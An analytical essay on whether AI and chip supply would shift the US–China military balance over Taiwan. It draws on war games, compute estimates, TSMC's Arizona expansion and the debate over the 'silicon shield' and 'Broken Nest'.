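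More memory alone won't close China's gap in computing power. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China can make for Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes the overall gap nearly 200 to one. By 2028 the memory gap should fall to 11 to one, but Nvidia's better chips would then get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, leaving an overall gap of about 100 to one.

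China's position could improve by 2030. In an optimistic case, with 18 times as much silicon going into HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That is about a seventh of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even if Nvidia's output didn't grow between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's yearly growth multiple would then have to be about 1.4 times Nvidia's for Huawei to draw level in 2036. If Nvidia's output grew by half each year after 2030, Huawei's would have to double every year for six years. It's hard to see how Huawei could do that without EUV or great success with stacked chips.

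China can much more easily meet the more modest aim of putting models at least as good as today's into a great many of its factories, offices and military systems. In the optimistic case, the chips Huawei makes in 2030 alone would have nearly as much computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025, which should be enough.

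## Whether better AI would change the military balance around Taiwan

If both countries have enough chips to use AI throughout their armed forces, AI's effect on the military balance around Taiwan will depend on what kind of attack China tries. A blockade is mostly a contest over fuel and shipping, while an invasion depends on whether China's landing ships survive the first few weeks.

### Four ways China could use force

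In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and search merchant ships bound for Taiwan and call this ordinary law enforcement. It could work without a shot being fired, because shipping companies might stop sailing to Taiwan once China had seized a few ships. Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, reports on 26 war games that CSIS ran on a 2028 crisis of this kind. The organisers fixed how far each side could escalate in 21 games and let the players decide in the other five. Taiwan's forces could defeat a quarantine as long as China's navy stayed out, though they might have to fire first.

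In a blockade, China would use its navy and air force. In a war game, it sank 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan with submarines and mines alone when the United States sent weapons but didn't fight. Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about ten days, its coal in seven weeks and its oil in 20 weeks. Electricity could fall to a fifth of its normal level, which would stop all manufacturing, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

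In the war games, American convoys usually kept Taiwan supplied, often with huge losses. Two of the five games without limits on escalation turned into general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Brookings (2022) modelled a blockade mathematically and concluded that neither side could reliably predict the outcome, because too much depended on how well each side's submarines, missile defences and command networks worked.

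China could also seize one of Taiwan's outlying islands. Kinmen is within sight of the Chinese city of Xiamen, so China hardly needs better AI to take it. The *Taiwan Relations Act* defines Taiwan as the main island and the nearby Penghu islands, not Kinmen, so Washington would have an excuse to do little. But Cancian warns that seizing an island might only push Taipei further from Beijing and closer to the United States.

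An invasion could give Beijing the whole island, but it is also the option most likely to end in a clear defeat.

### The invasion that CSIS played 24 times

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes the best-known public war game of an invasion of Taiwan, which CSIS set in 2026 and ran 24 times. Players chose the strategies, and fixed rules based on past battles and published weapons data decided the results. The organisers ran the scenario they considered most likely three times, then changed their assumptions, usually in China's favour.

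Every game began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers then crossed the strait. In the most likely scenario, American and Japanese forces sank at least 90% of the larger landing ships, and the troops ashore ran short of supplies. China clearly lost two of the three runs of this scenario. In the third, it captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes prevented it from using the port.

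| Average losses per run | Most likely scenario | Assumptions that favoured China |
|---|---|---|
| American combat aircraft | 270 | 484 |
| American ships | 17 | 14 |
| Japanese combat aircraft | 112 | 161 |
| Japanese ships | 26 | 14 |
| Chinese combat aircraft | 155 | 327 |
| Chinese ships | 138 | 113 |

China did not win a clear victory in any of the runs in the right-hand column, but most of them ended in stalemate, and three of those stalemates were trending in China's favor. China did win when Taiwan had to fight alone.

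Cancian and colleagues conclude that China would probably fail if four conditions held: Taiwan resisted, the United States joined the fighting within days, American aircraft could use bases in Japan, and the United States had enough long-range anti-ship missiles. The last condition is doubtful because, in the most likely scenario, American players fired the entire stock of their best anti-ship missile, about 450, in the first week.

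*Target Taiwan* (2025), from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, is more pessimistic. It predicts that Chinese missiles would keep American surface ships away and damage the airfields, leaving most of the fighting to submarines that probably lack the firepower to change the outcome. The CSIS game also covers only the first three or four weeks. After an earlier war game, Pettyjohn (2022) of CNAS urged the Pentagon to plan for a long war as well as a quick invasion.

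Neither CSIS project tested what would happen if one side had better AI, but the four conditions give some idea of where it could matter. AI could help with finding targets, hitting them, and reacting quickly. It could not ensure that Taiwan resists or that Japan lets American pilots use its runways.

### Finding ships and submarines

Better AI would help most with targets that are hard to find. An invasion fleet is easy to find because it has to cross a narrow strait and then wait off the beaches for days while it unloads. American submarines and distant aircraft carriers are much better hidden, so in an invasion, better detection would probably help China more than its opponents.

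The PLA is interested in using AI to find ships and submarines. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related products that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to track ships by combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors, or to pick out submarines from underwater sound. Others were for records of sea temperature, salinity and background noise, which a detection system needs to recognise anything unusual.

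These requests show what the PLA wants, but not that any of it works. A better algorithm can extract a faint signal from noisy data, but it can't recover a sound that never reached the sensor. A submarine's crew can also move more quietly or use decoys. If China did solve the problem of detecting submarines, the United States would lose one of its main strengths. In the CSIS invasion game, American submarines got among the Chinese fleet and did great damage, although there were too few of them.

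The same improvement in underwater detection that could help China in an invasion could help Taiwan in a blockade. Merchant ships are large, slow and heading for a handful of ports, so China can find them without advanced AI. The defenders would have the harder job of finding Chinese submarines and mines.

### Missiles and drones

The CSIS invasion game assumes that one interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile. Ships fire two interceptors at each missile, so the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If better software raised each interceptor's chance to 80%, the chance that both miss would fall to 4%.

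AI could also save interceptors. A ship that could tell quickly enough whether its first interceptor had missed would fire a second only when needed. It would stop the same 91% of missiles with an average of 1.3 interceptors per missile instead of two. That could matter a great deal, because American ships in the game often ran out of interceptors before China ran out of missiles.

Better ship defences might help China more than the United States. Cancian and colleagues expected weaker defences on both sides to hurt China more, because it would have far more ships within range of enemy missiles. By the same reasoning, if AI improved both sides' defences equally, more of the invasion fleet would survive.

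All of this assumes the defences work roughly as their makers say. In past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27%. Under the game's usual assumptions, only 6% to 7% get through. This uncertainty about existing defences is larger than the improvement from AI in the example above.

AI can improve the missiles too, but it can't quickly make more of them. If better targeting raised the hit rate of America's 450 best anti-ship missiles from an assumed one in five to one in four, they would score about 112 hits instead of 90. Getting that many hits at the old rate would take about 112 more missiles. The gain would be useful, but the United States could get the same result by ordering more missiles a few years earlier.

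Cheap drones seem more promising for Taiwan. Ukraine, with almost no navy, used sea drones and missiles to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast. Drones that recognise their own targets can also continue an attack when the enemy jams their radio link. These weapons should favour the defender near the beaches, where landing ships have to gather.

But Taiwan would need to have the drones before the war. In the invasion game, China cut the island off for weeks or months, so America couldn't keep sending weapons as it has to Ukraine. Taiwan's advantage therefore depends on how many drones it has stored as well as on how capable they are. China also makes most of the world's small commercial drones and could use them against Taiwan's defenders. One PLA request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

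### Cyberattacks

Cancian and colleagues treated cyberattacks as "significant but not magical". For instance, an American attack on the power supply of some Chinese ports cut the amount China could ship by 20% for one half-week turn of the game. If China would otherwise have shipped the same amount every turn, the attack would reduce its total over three weeks by only about 3%.

The game let players use such an attack only once, because defenders would then repair the flaw it used. A much better AI might find a new flaw every few days. If it could cut China's supply shipments by 20% every turn, that might be enough to stop an invasion whose troops were already running short. American models are well ahead of Chinese ones in long hacking tests, so a lead in models may matter most for these attacks.

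The defender can use AI too, and has the advantage that it can inspect and repair its own systems. In August 2026, AI companies and others predicted that attacks would become more numerous and more complicated, but also described a "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Taiwan could use that time to secure its power grid and ports. But repairs to industrial equipment are often slow because an engineer may have to shut it down first.

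China would still have an advantage at the start of a war because it could choose the date and break into networks long before. Probasco and colleagues cite the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon hacking campaigns as signs that China can already monitor American telecommunications and may be able to disrupt important infrastructure. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that it can be hard to prove who carried out a covert attack. That makes cyberattacks attractive in a quarantine, when Beijing would want to increase pressure without giving Washington a clear reason to fight.

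### A sudden advantage in codebreaking

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had been testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, and have published neither their methods nor the names of the affected systems.

They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

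AI had begun to produce results in this field only a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use, but by December AI had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day.

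A country can start using a new method for breaking a cipher almost at once, unlike a new missile. The method needs no factory, although it may need a lot of computing power, and the enemy may not know that anything has changed. In 1942 American codebreakers read enough of Japan's naval messages to learn that it planned to attack Midway. The US Navy was waiting and sank four Japanese aircraft carriers. The Navy still needed its own carriers to do this, and Japan could have ended the American advantage by changing its codes in time.

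The December discovery may give Washington less of an advantage than that, because Beijing now knows about it. Tangermann (2026) reported in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of sensitive American systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Chinese officials can read the warning and replace their own systems. China also uses some ciphers of its own, and nobody has said publicly whether they share the weaknesses.

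If a Chinese laboratory made the same discovery six months after the Americans, Anthropic and OpenAI might finish moving their own systems to the new encryption standards at about the same time, since they plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Armed forces would probably take longer, because their old radios, satellites and weapons are hard to update. New ciphers also can't protect messages that an enemy has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

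The PLA may be interested in old messages too. In one request, it sought AI to test the strength of several ciphers, apparently including MISTY1, which Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Old messages might reveal how Japan and the United States planned to respond to an attack, though they would seldom reveal where a ship is today.

Codebreaking therefore favours whichever side makes the discovery first and keeps it secret, whether that side is attacking or defending. A lead of a few months could be enough if it came at the start of a war.

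### Supplies and command

AI could help China schedule its ships and decide what to load first. But in the invasion wargame, the main delay was getting troops and equipment ashore before China had a working port, and better scheduling can't make up for the unloading capacity lost when a pier is damaged.

Better AI might help American aircraft survive. In war games, about 90% of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were destroyed on the ground by Chinese missiles, many of them at a few crowded bases. Spreading aircraft over civilian airfields would force China to use more missiles, but mechanics, fuel and spare parts would have to move too. AI could make that easier to organise if Japan opened the airfields and the US Air Force practised using them. In a blockade, AI could help Taiwan ration its fuel, but it couldn't make ten days of natural gas last for months.

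Faster command seems to help the defender more. In simulated invasions, China got many more troops ashore when Taiwan was slow to move its forces or the United States entered the war late. AI that spotted invasion preparations early and suggested where to send reinforcements could reduce the first delay. It would do less about the second, which depends mostly on the US president.

Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for systems that help commanders make decisions, and say the PLA values these partly because it worries about the quality of its officers. The PLA also has a centralised command in which political officers share authority with military ones. An AI adviser could give an inexperienced officer a sensible plan, but it could also let senior leaders in Beijing control even more of the details, which would be dangerous if an enemy cut their communications.

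China last fought a major war in 1979, so its AI systems would have to learn mainly from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. They might give bad advice when US forces did something unexpected. The United States has more experience, but none of it comes from fighting an opponent like China.

### Who is putting AI to military use faster?

Most of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. This suggests that the PLA is trying many ideas at once and expects some to fail.

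A related study by Georgetown University's CSET counted 1,560 organisations that had won at least one of 2,857 AI-related contracts. Eleven of the 15 that won the most contracts were state companies or research institutes with links to the defence industry. The PLA is therefore reaching new suppliers but still relies heavily on old ones. Neither study shows how many of the resulting systems ordinary units now use.

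The United States has had trouble turning prototypes into weapons in large numbers. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, largely to offset China's greater numbers. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The shortfall was due less to the quality of American AI than to the difficulty of buying, building and integrating so many machines quickly.

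A dispute with Anthropic has also made it harder for the Pentagon to use some of the best American models. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). An American lead in AI does little for American forces if the government and the company with the best model can't agree on how to use it.

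American forces have more practice using AI in war than Chinese forces. They used it to sort intelligence and help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. That is better evidence than a procurement request because it shows that commanders will use these tools under pressure. But Iran had much weaker air defences, a much weaker navy and far fewer missiles than China, and it couldn't jam or deceive American sensors on the same scale. Success there doesn't show that the tools would work as well around Taiwan.

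According to The Decoder, three CSET researchers think that the United States is still ahead in computing power and operational experience, but that slow procurement and disputes with AI companies are weakening its position. This seems right to me. China's requests show ambition, while the American record includes both actual use and delays. There isn't enough public evidence to say which country's armed forces use AI better.

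### How long a lead of months would last

Suppose an American laboratory builds a model that is much better at recognising ships, and a Chinese laboratory matches it six months later. If the US military needs 24 months to put its model into service and the PLA needs 12, the PLA will be using its version 18 months after the American model is built, six months before the US military.

How long each military takes to field new AI is unknown, and the PLA could easily be slower than the US military. But these delays are probably longer than the current lag between the two countries' models, so for weapons, a difference in how fast the militaries adopt AI can easily matter more than a difference in how fast the laboratories develop it. Old equipment also limits both sides, since a ship launched in 2026 may still be in service in 2050.

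Cyberattacks and codebreaking are the main exceptions, because a military can use a new method in days and may lose it just as quickly once the enemy finds out. An attacker can plan around such a brief advantage more easily than a defender, because the attacker chooses when the war begins. But Beijing would be taking a great risk if it invaded because of a secret method that the Americans might discover and block the next day.

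A much larger lead could change this. If American models were two years ahead and improving quickly, they might also help engineers design weapons, test them in simulation and run the factories that make them. The gap between the two militaries could then grow. I would still expect the effect on a war over Taiwan to come some years after the lead in models.

### What America's allies would do

America's allies would have to respond to what they believed about the military balance, even if nobody could be sure it had changed. Japan's response would matter most because American fighter aircraft need its bases. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Such a threat is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally.

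If Tokyo thought China was gaining, it could buy more missiles, build shelters for aircraft and work more closely with Washington. It could also decide that the war was too dangerous and bar American aircraft based in Japan from taking part. Beijing would have a reason to encourage this by promising not to attack Japan. In one of the three CSIS runs of the same scenario, the Chinese players chose not to attack bases in Japan, but in the other two they struck airfields across the country. I think Japan would be more likely to arm itself than stand aside, because a Chinese victory would put Chinese forces just over 100 kilometres from Japan's nearest inhabited island.

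South Korea would worry first about North Korea. About 28,500 American troops are based in the South, and Seoul wouldn't want many of them to leave for Taiwan. Polls regularly find that most South Koreans favour their country having its own nuclear weapons. That option would look more attractive if they came to believe the United States could no longer protect its allies from China, although it could bring sanctions and a new crisis with Pyongyang.

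The Philippines lets American forces use nine of its bases, including several in the north, close to Taiwan. Its policy may depend more on who is president than on AI. Rodrigo Duterte moved the country towards Beijing after 2016, and his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., moved it back towards Washington. Another president takes office in 2028. A leader who thought China would win might limit American access to keep the country from becoming a target.

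Australia has more choice because it is farther away. Cancian suggests that it could help against a blockade by letting ships transfer cargo in its ports before the dangerous journey to Taiwan, though Japan's ports are closer. Australia also plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. If it lost confidence in the United States, it could spend more on defending its own coast, but it has few ways to replace those submarines quickly.

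A growing American advantage could also make allies more willing to help, if they expected to lose fewer ships and aircraft, or lead them to spend less on their own forces, if they expected America to manage without them. Lower spending could weaken Taiwan's defense. Even in the CSIS runs that China clearly lost, Taiwan's own army had to hold the invaders near the beaches, and American aircraft needed Japanese runways.

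## Whether Taiwan's chip factories deter war or invite it

Before attacking Taiwan, China's leaders would have to consider both whether they could win and what a war would do to the island's chip factories. Some analysts think the factories protect Taiwan because losing them would badly hurt everyone. Others think they give China a reason to invade. A newer argument is that China could gain just by shutting the factories down, because America now needs them more than China does.

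### How much of the AI industry depends on Taiwan

The common claim that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips goes back to a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association. The study estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for processors below 10 nanometres in 2019. Their 2024 study put the share at 69% in 2022, with South Korea holding the rest. It projected that Taiwan's share would fall to 47% by 2032, when the United States would have 28%.

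Those later figures understate how heavily AI depends on Taiwan. South Korea's share is mostly Samsung's factories, which make few of the leading AI processors. TSMC makes nearly all of them and does almost all of its advanced packaging in Taiwan. Other Taiwanese companies build the servers. AMD's Helios system, a rival to Nvidia's newest, relies on two Taiwanese packaging companies and three Taiwanese server makers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

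### What Arizona can replace

In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American factory, and it has since raised its planned investment there from $12 billion to $265 billion. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 chip and packaging plants in the plan, but only one is in production.

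| Arizona plant | Manufacturing process | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First chip factory | 4-nanometre | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre | Building finished; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometre and its successor, A16 | Volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2-nanometre class | Early construction |
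| Fifth | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December; no production date |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction |

Most of these dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The second factory's structure was complete in 2025, but TSMC was not due to start moving in equipment until the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Engineers then have to get the production line working reliably, and customers have to test their designs on it.

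TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan in 2022, so its factories in Phoenix, Arizona, will be about five years behind. The main American AI chips moved to 3-nanometre technology this year. The Phoenix factories can therefore make Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, but not its newest processors.

TSMC's Arizona plant can't finish Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor have signed a ten-year agreement to expand this work in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). Nvidia will pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to add capacity in Arizona, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to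 expand US chip packaging*.

Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in January 2029, which looks unachievable. Around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and better chips will be in Arizona once it completes the factories it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. The construction schedule there already ran past 2030 before the latest expansion, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

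### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The idea is that China would hold back from attacking Taiwan because an attack would wreck an industry that China's economy depends on and give America a strong reason to intervene.

The losses from a war would be enormous. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics, the news company's research arm, published the best-known estimate, which put them at about $10 trillion in the first year.

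| Loss of output in the first year | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War that draws in the United States | 10.2% | 40% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Blockade | 5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 3.3% |

Other estimates for a blockade are lower or less complete. In 2023, the Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian research group, put the first-year loss at 2.8% of world output. Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response. All three estimates predate most of the AI boom. American companies now spend far more on data centres that need Taiwanese chips, so the American share of the losses has probably grown.

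In either case, China would lose more than twice as large a share of its output as America, which is the best evidence that Taiwan's chip factories deter war. But much of that loss would come from sanctions, closed shipping lanes and frightened investors, which China would face even if Taiwan made no chips.

It's also hard to credit chips with keeping the peace so far. China had already gone nearly four decades without invading Taiwan when TSMC was founded in 1987. Governments have also fought ruinous wars with their trading partners. Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914, a few years after the writer Norman Angell had argued that conquest no longer brought economic gain.

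The shield also depends on China continuing to need Taiwan's chips. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from about 20% in 2019 to 11% in 2024, and Washington has since tightened the rules again. Some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Washington had let TSMC check for itself whether a design was weak enough to escape American controls. Under the new rules, TSMC must presume that the controls cover affected Chinese customers' advanced chips. It has halted these customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they get a US licence, and generally limits them to 28- or 40-nanometre processes, without fast memory or advanced packaging.

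China still buys Taiwanese-made chips designed by non-Chinese companies. The US list of approved designers includes Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, whose processors go into many Chinese phones. A halt in supply from Taiwan would therefore still close many Chinese assembly lines, but it would do much less damage to Chinese AI than it would have a few years ago.

### The factories as a prize

In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a state-backed Chinese think tank, said China must seize TSMC if the West sanctioned China as it had sanctioned Russia. If China could capture the factories and run them, it would solve most of its chip problem at once.

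China would find it much easier to capture Taiwan's chip factories than to run them. TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, Japanese chemicals and coatings, and American equipment and software. ASML's engineers maintain its machines on site, and in 2024 the company reportedly assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate because they depend on constant contact with suppliers and customers abroad.

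China would also need the factories' staff. Chipmaking has hundreds of steps and goes wrong in ways the manuals don't cover, and the people who know how to fix it might flee or refuse to help. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an online forum, argues that after a war China would have great difficulty winning their cooperation or replacing them, and that the main effect would be the loss of Taiwan's production for everyone.

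Captured EUV machines would still have some value, because Chinese engineers could take dozens of them apart and might save years in building their own. That would help Huawei in the 2030s but wouldn't supply it with chips the following spring.

Beijing is more likely to benefit from the factories if it does not fight for them. If a blockade forced Taipei to give in, the factories would be intact and most of the engineers would still be in Taiwan, although foreign companies could refuse to supply the factories. The forum essay also suggests that Washington might loosen its export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, as part of a settlement. That seems most likely if the president regarded chips as an ordinary export and cared more about ending the crisis.

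### The plan to destroy them

McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that China could not expect to capture them. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs could stay whole beneath a broken nest.

"Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" proposes that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invades. The paper favors a threat that doesn't depend on America's willingness to fight, because it argues that China might already be able to take the island despite American help. Taiwan could design a mechanism to destroy the factories automatically in an invasion. The United States would plan to evacuate the engineers, and Taiwan could announce that it would fire missiles at SMIC's factory in Shanghai. Sweden had made a similar threat about its own iron mines to deter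 Nazi Germany.

The plan also had a conciliatory half. Washington would say plainly that it had no plans to support Taiwan's independence, so that Beijing wouldn't think it had to choose between invading and losing the island for good. McKinney and Harris recall that Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he wouldn't want Taiwan back yet because it was "not wantable", and they hoped to keep the island unattractive to Beijing.

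They accept that the threat would be hard to make credible, because Taiwan's leaders would have to destroy the country's most valuable company just when they most needed money and foreign support. An automatic trigger would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could cause the disaster the trigger was meant to prevent.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues against destroying TSMC, because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles and losing them would help China in the war. It favors a chip embargo, which would punish China and leave the factories standing.

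The plan is also less likely to work now than when McKinney and Harris wrote. TSMC was then China's most important chip supplier, and China made only 6% of the chips it used. Today the threat would frighten American AI companies more than Chinese ones. Threatening an embargo would also be less effective now, because Washington has already cut off the AI chips it would threaten to withhold.

### Would China gain from a halt?

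According to the denial argument, if China can't get the best chips, it would lose little AI capacity if Taiwan stopped making them, while America would lose a lot. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that Washington should want China to depend on TSMC for this reason, and should restrict chipmaking machines instead.

Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, argues that AI has raised Taiwan's value more for Washington than for Beijing. Xi has tied his legacy to unification, but Hsiao's best evidence is that Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. Hsiao reasons that a government planning to invade for the sake of TSMC would be unlikely to make its companies do without it. The Financial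 Times had reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter controls on AI technology, according to Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026).

This is a good reply to the prize argument, but it strengthens the denial argument. If China stopped using Taiwan's factories, it would have less to lose if they were destroyed. The proposal may never become a rule, but American restrictions have had much of the same effect since November. In effect, both governments are reducing China's use of Taiwan's factories.

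Others expect AI to make Beijing more interested in Taiwan. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese leaders consider an invasion or a blockade because America has so much more computing power. A blockade would be well suited to limiting that advantage, since it could stop chip production by cutting off Taiwan's fuel, and China could lift it later. According to the forum essay, a war could easily come for older reasons, before either government takes AGI seriously. That fits Hsiao's account of Beijing's motives, and in such a war the effect on computing power would be incidental.

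### If Taiwan's production stopped

How much a halt would help China catch up depends heavily on the assumptions. If America had five times China's computing power and gained no more, while China's grew by 50% a year, China would draw level in about four years, because 1.5⁴ is about five.

| American lead when production stops | American growth per year | Chinese growth per year | Years until level |
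|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 7 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 4.8 |
| 5 to 1 | −10%, as old chips fail | 50% | 3.2 |
| 5 to 1 | 20% | 50% | 7.2 |
| 5 to 1 | 0 | 20% | 8.8 |
| 7 to 1 | 20% | 20% | Never |

A growth rate of 50% is too high for China at first. If the world's stock of AI chips triples again in 2026, it will reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s, of which China would have about five million. China will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million this year, which is about 22% of its own stock, and some of these chips need foreign memory, which China is running out of. A war would also end most smuggling and renting of chips. If Taiwan's production stopped in 2027, China would probably need most of a decade to catch up with America, even if America added no chips.

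Arizona alone could increase America's stock of AI computing power by about 17% in the first year. If the Phoenix factory gave 10,000 wafers a month to AI chips and got 20 finished Blackwell processors from each, it would make 2.4 million processors a year. At about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 each, they would equal about 6 million H100s, while America's existing stock would equal about 36 million. The factory would have to turn away other customers to do this. Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar.

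But the wafers would be useless without packaging and memory. For now America would have to improvise the packaging, perhaps with Intel, which has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico. Intel also makes advanced processors in Arizona, but engineers would have to redo much of an Nvidia chip's design to move it from TSMC's process to Intel's, which could take a year or more. Most fast memory comes from South Korea, whose shipping might be in danger, and Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan. Zero growth for a year or two is therefore quite possible.

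The length of the halt matters too. The forum essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 2021 industry study estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Even a 20-month halt would cut a five-to-one lead to about 2.5 to one if China's computing power grew by 50% a year.

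A later halt could help China more, because its factories should be producing many more chips by then. Rhodium Group's estimates of the American lead in 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1. If American computing power stopped growing and China's grew by 50% a year, China would catch up in less than three years on the lowest estimate and in seven on the highest. But Arizona should have its own packaging plants by 2030, so American growth would be less likely to stop.

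Chinese factories might not escape the war either. They depend on Japanese materials and on spare parts for Dutch machines, and an embargo would cut off both. America might bomb them, or China might disable the factories in Arizona with cyberattacks and provoke an attack on China's factories. If neither country could make chips, America would keep its advantage in existing chips.

China would be catching up with a rival that had stopped, but it would have fewer chips than in peacetime. If its computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, it would grow fivefold in four years instead of sixteenfold. This makes sense only to a government that cares more about America's lead than about its own progress, and cares enough to accept losing perhaps a sixth of its economy. A Chinese leader who expected superintelligence within a few years might have those priorities. Beijing's reluctance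 to let its laboratories buy Nvidia's H200s suggests that its present leaders don't.

### Would moving the factories make America less willing to fight?

Many people in Taiwan worry that each chip factory built in Arizona gives Americans less reason to defend the island. If the United States could make all the chips it needed at home, a president who sees arms sales to Taiwan as something to bargain with might decide that the island wasn't worth a war.

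Beijing encourages a version of this fear. In June, Taiwan was considering much stricter controls on AI chip sales to China, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted an expert who warned that Taiwan risked becoming a "hollowed-out island" by using its chip industry to please Washington.

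American officials reply that relying on Taiwan's chips makes it harder for America to help the island. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he had proposed that America and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. If Taiwan made 95% of them, he asked, how would America get the chips it needed to protect the island? Taiwan's government rejected the proposal. Lutnick had an interest in winning factories for the United States, but if China blockaded Taiwan, a president who expected the AI industry to stop within weeks would be under great pressure to settle on China's terms.

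America has reasons to care about Taiwan besides the chip factories. Washington signed its defence treaty with Taipei more than 30 years before TSMC existed, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in the crisis of 1995–96, when few Americans had heard of the company. McKinney and Harris cite the survival of a democracy and the boost that conquest would give to China's position in East Asia. Those reasons would remain without the factories, though they may matter less to Trump than to most of his predecessors.

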